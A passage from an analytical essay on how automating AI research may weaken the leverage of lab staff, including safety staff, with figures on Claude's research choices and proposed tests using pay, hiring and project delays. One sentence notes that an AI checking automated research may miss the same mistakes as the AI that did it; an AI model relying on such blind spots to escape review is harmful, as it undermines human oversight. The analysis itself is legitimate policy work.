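People who direct research have more time before automation weakens their threat to leave. One Anthropic experiment compared the next steps that Claude and a human researcher chose at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But BeInCrypto notes that the sessions were ones where the researcher then took a wrong turn, which makes the human look worse than usual. Anthropic also said that Claude had not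 yet shown the taste to judge which problems matter most.

That advantage may not last long either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027. There are also few research directors, so the company could keep them happy with money or a say over their own projects while ignoring everyone else.

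Safety staff are a different case, because how much a company needs them depends partly on what it is willing to release without them. Automated research gives them more to check, and an AI checking that research might miss the same mistakes as the AI that did it. This makes safety staff's work more valuable to the public, but it gives them leverage only if the company thinks it can't go ahead without their approval, perhaps because of a law, a large customer or an outside auditor.

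Safety staff have also drawn much of their influence from colleagues who build the models and care about safety. OpenAI would not give its superalignment team the promised computing power even when Jan Leike was ready to leave. A threat to leave from the people who train its main models would have been harder to ignore. If AI replaces those people first, safety staff could lose their most useful allies while still having plenty of work themselves.

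### Where else they could work

Automation may also shrink outside options, since rivals are building the same kind of AI. If qC falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while qL rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the sought-after researchers move from the third row of the first table to the first row, and the policy falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Staff don't campaign in either row, so an outsider who watched for petitions and protests would see no change.

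Automation would weaken the threat to leave less if companies automate at different speeds, as they may. If Anthropic is well ahead of Google in automating research, its researchers could still find work at Google for some time. AI could even make starting a company a better alternative, because a small team can now do more. But the founders would need computing power, and might have to rent their best models from the employer they had just left.

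### How to tell which view is right

Pay is the easiest evidence to find, but it is easy to misread. Rivals were still competing for famous researchers in 2026, when Claude already wrote most of Anthropic's code, so employers evidently did not think AI could replace those researchers yet. High pay doesn't show that they will stay valuable, because a company that expects to automate research in 2027 has a strong incentive to pay highly for people who can help it do so before its rivals. Comparing jobs at the same company is more useful. If AI is replacing staff, pay should weaken first for engineers whose work it does well, while pay for research directors holds up. If AI makes everyone who remains more valuable, pay should rise for both groups.

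The time a company takes to fill a post is ambiguous on its own, because a job may stay open for six months either because nobody suitable exists or because AI is doing the work and the company is in no hurry. Raising the salary on offer suggests a shortage of suitable candidates, while withdrawing the advertisement without hiring anyone suggests that AI is doing the work. Raises for the departed employee's coworkers would also help to distinguish the two explanations. Jäger and colleagues found that German firms raised coworkers' pay after an employee died, and such raises should be smaller if AI can cover the missing work.

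The best test would be how long projects are delayed after someone leaves, because that shows most directly what the company lost. Researchers would need to compare similar projects, some of which unexpectedly lost someone to illness or a refused visa, for the same reason that Jäger and colleagues studied deaths rather than resignations. If each loss delays a project by more than it would have a few years ago, staff have gained leverage. Lovely's warning is coming true if the delays shrink towards zero, first for engineers and then for the people who direct research.

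Companies hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it, particularly if staff could use it to work out how much they are worth to the company. Anthropic has said it will give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. The evaluators could also measure how long work is delayed after employees leave.
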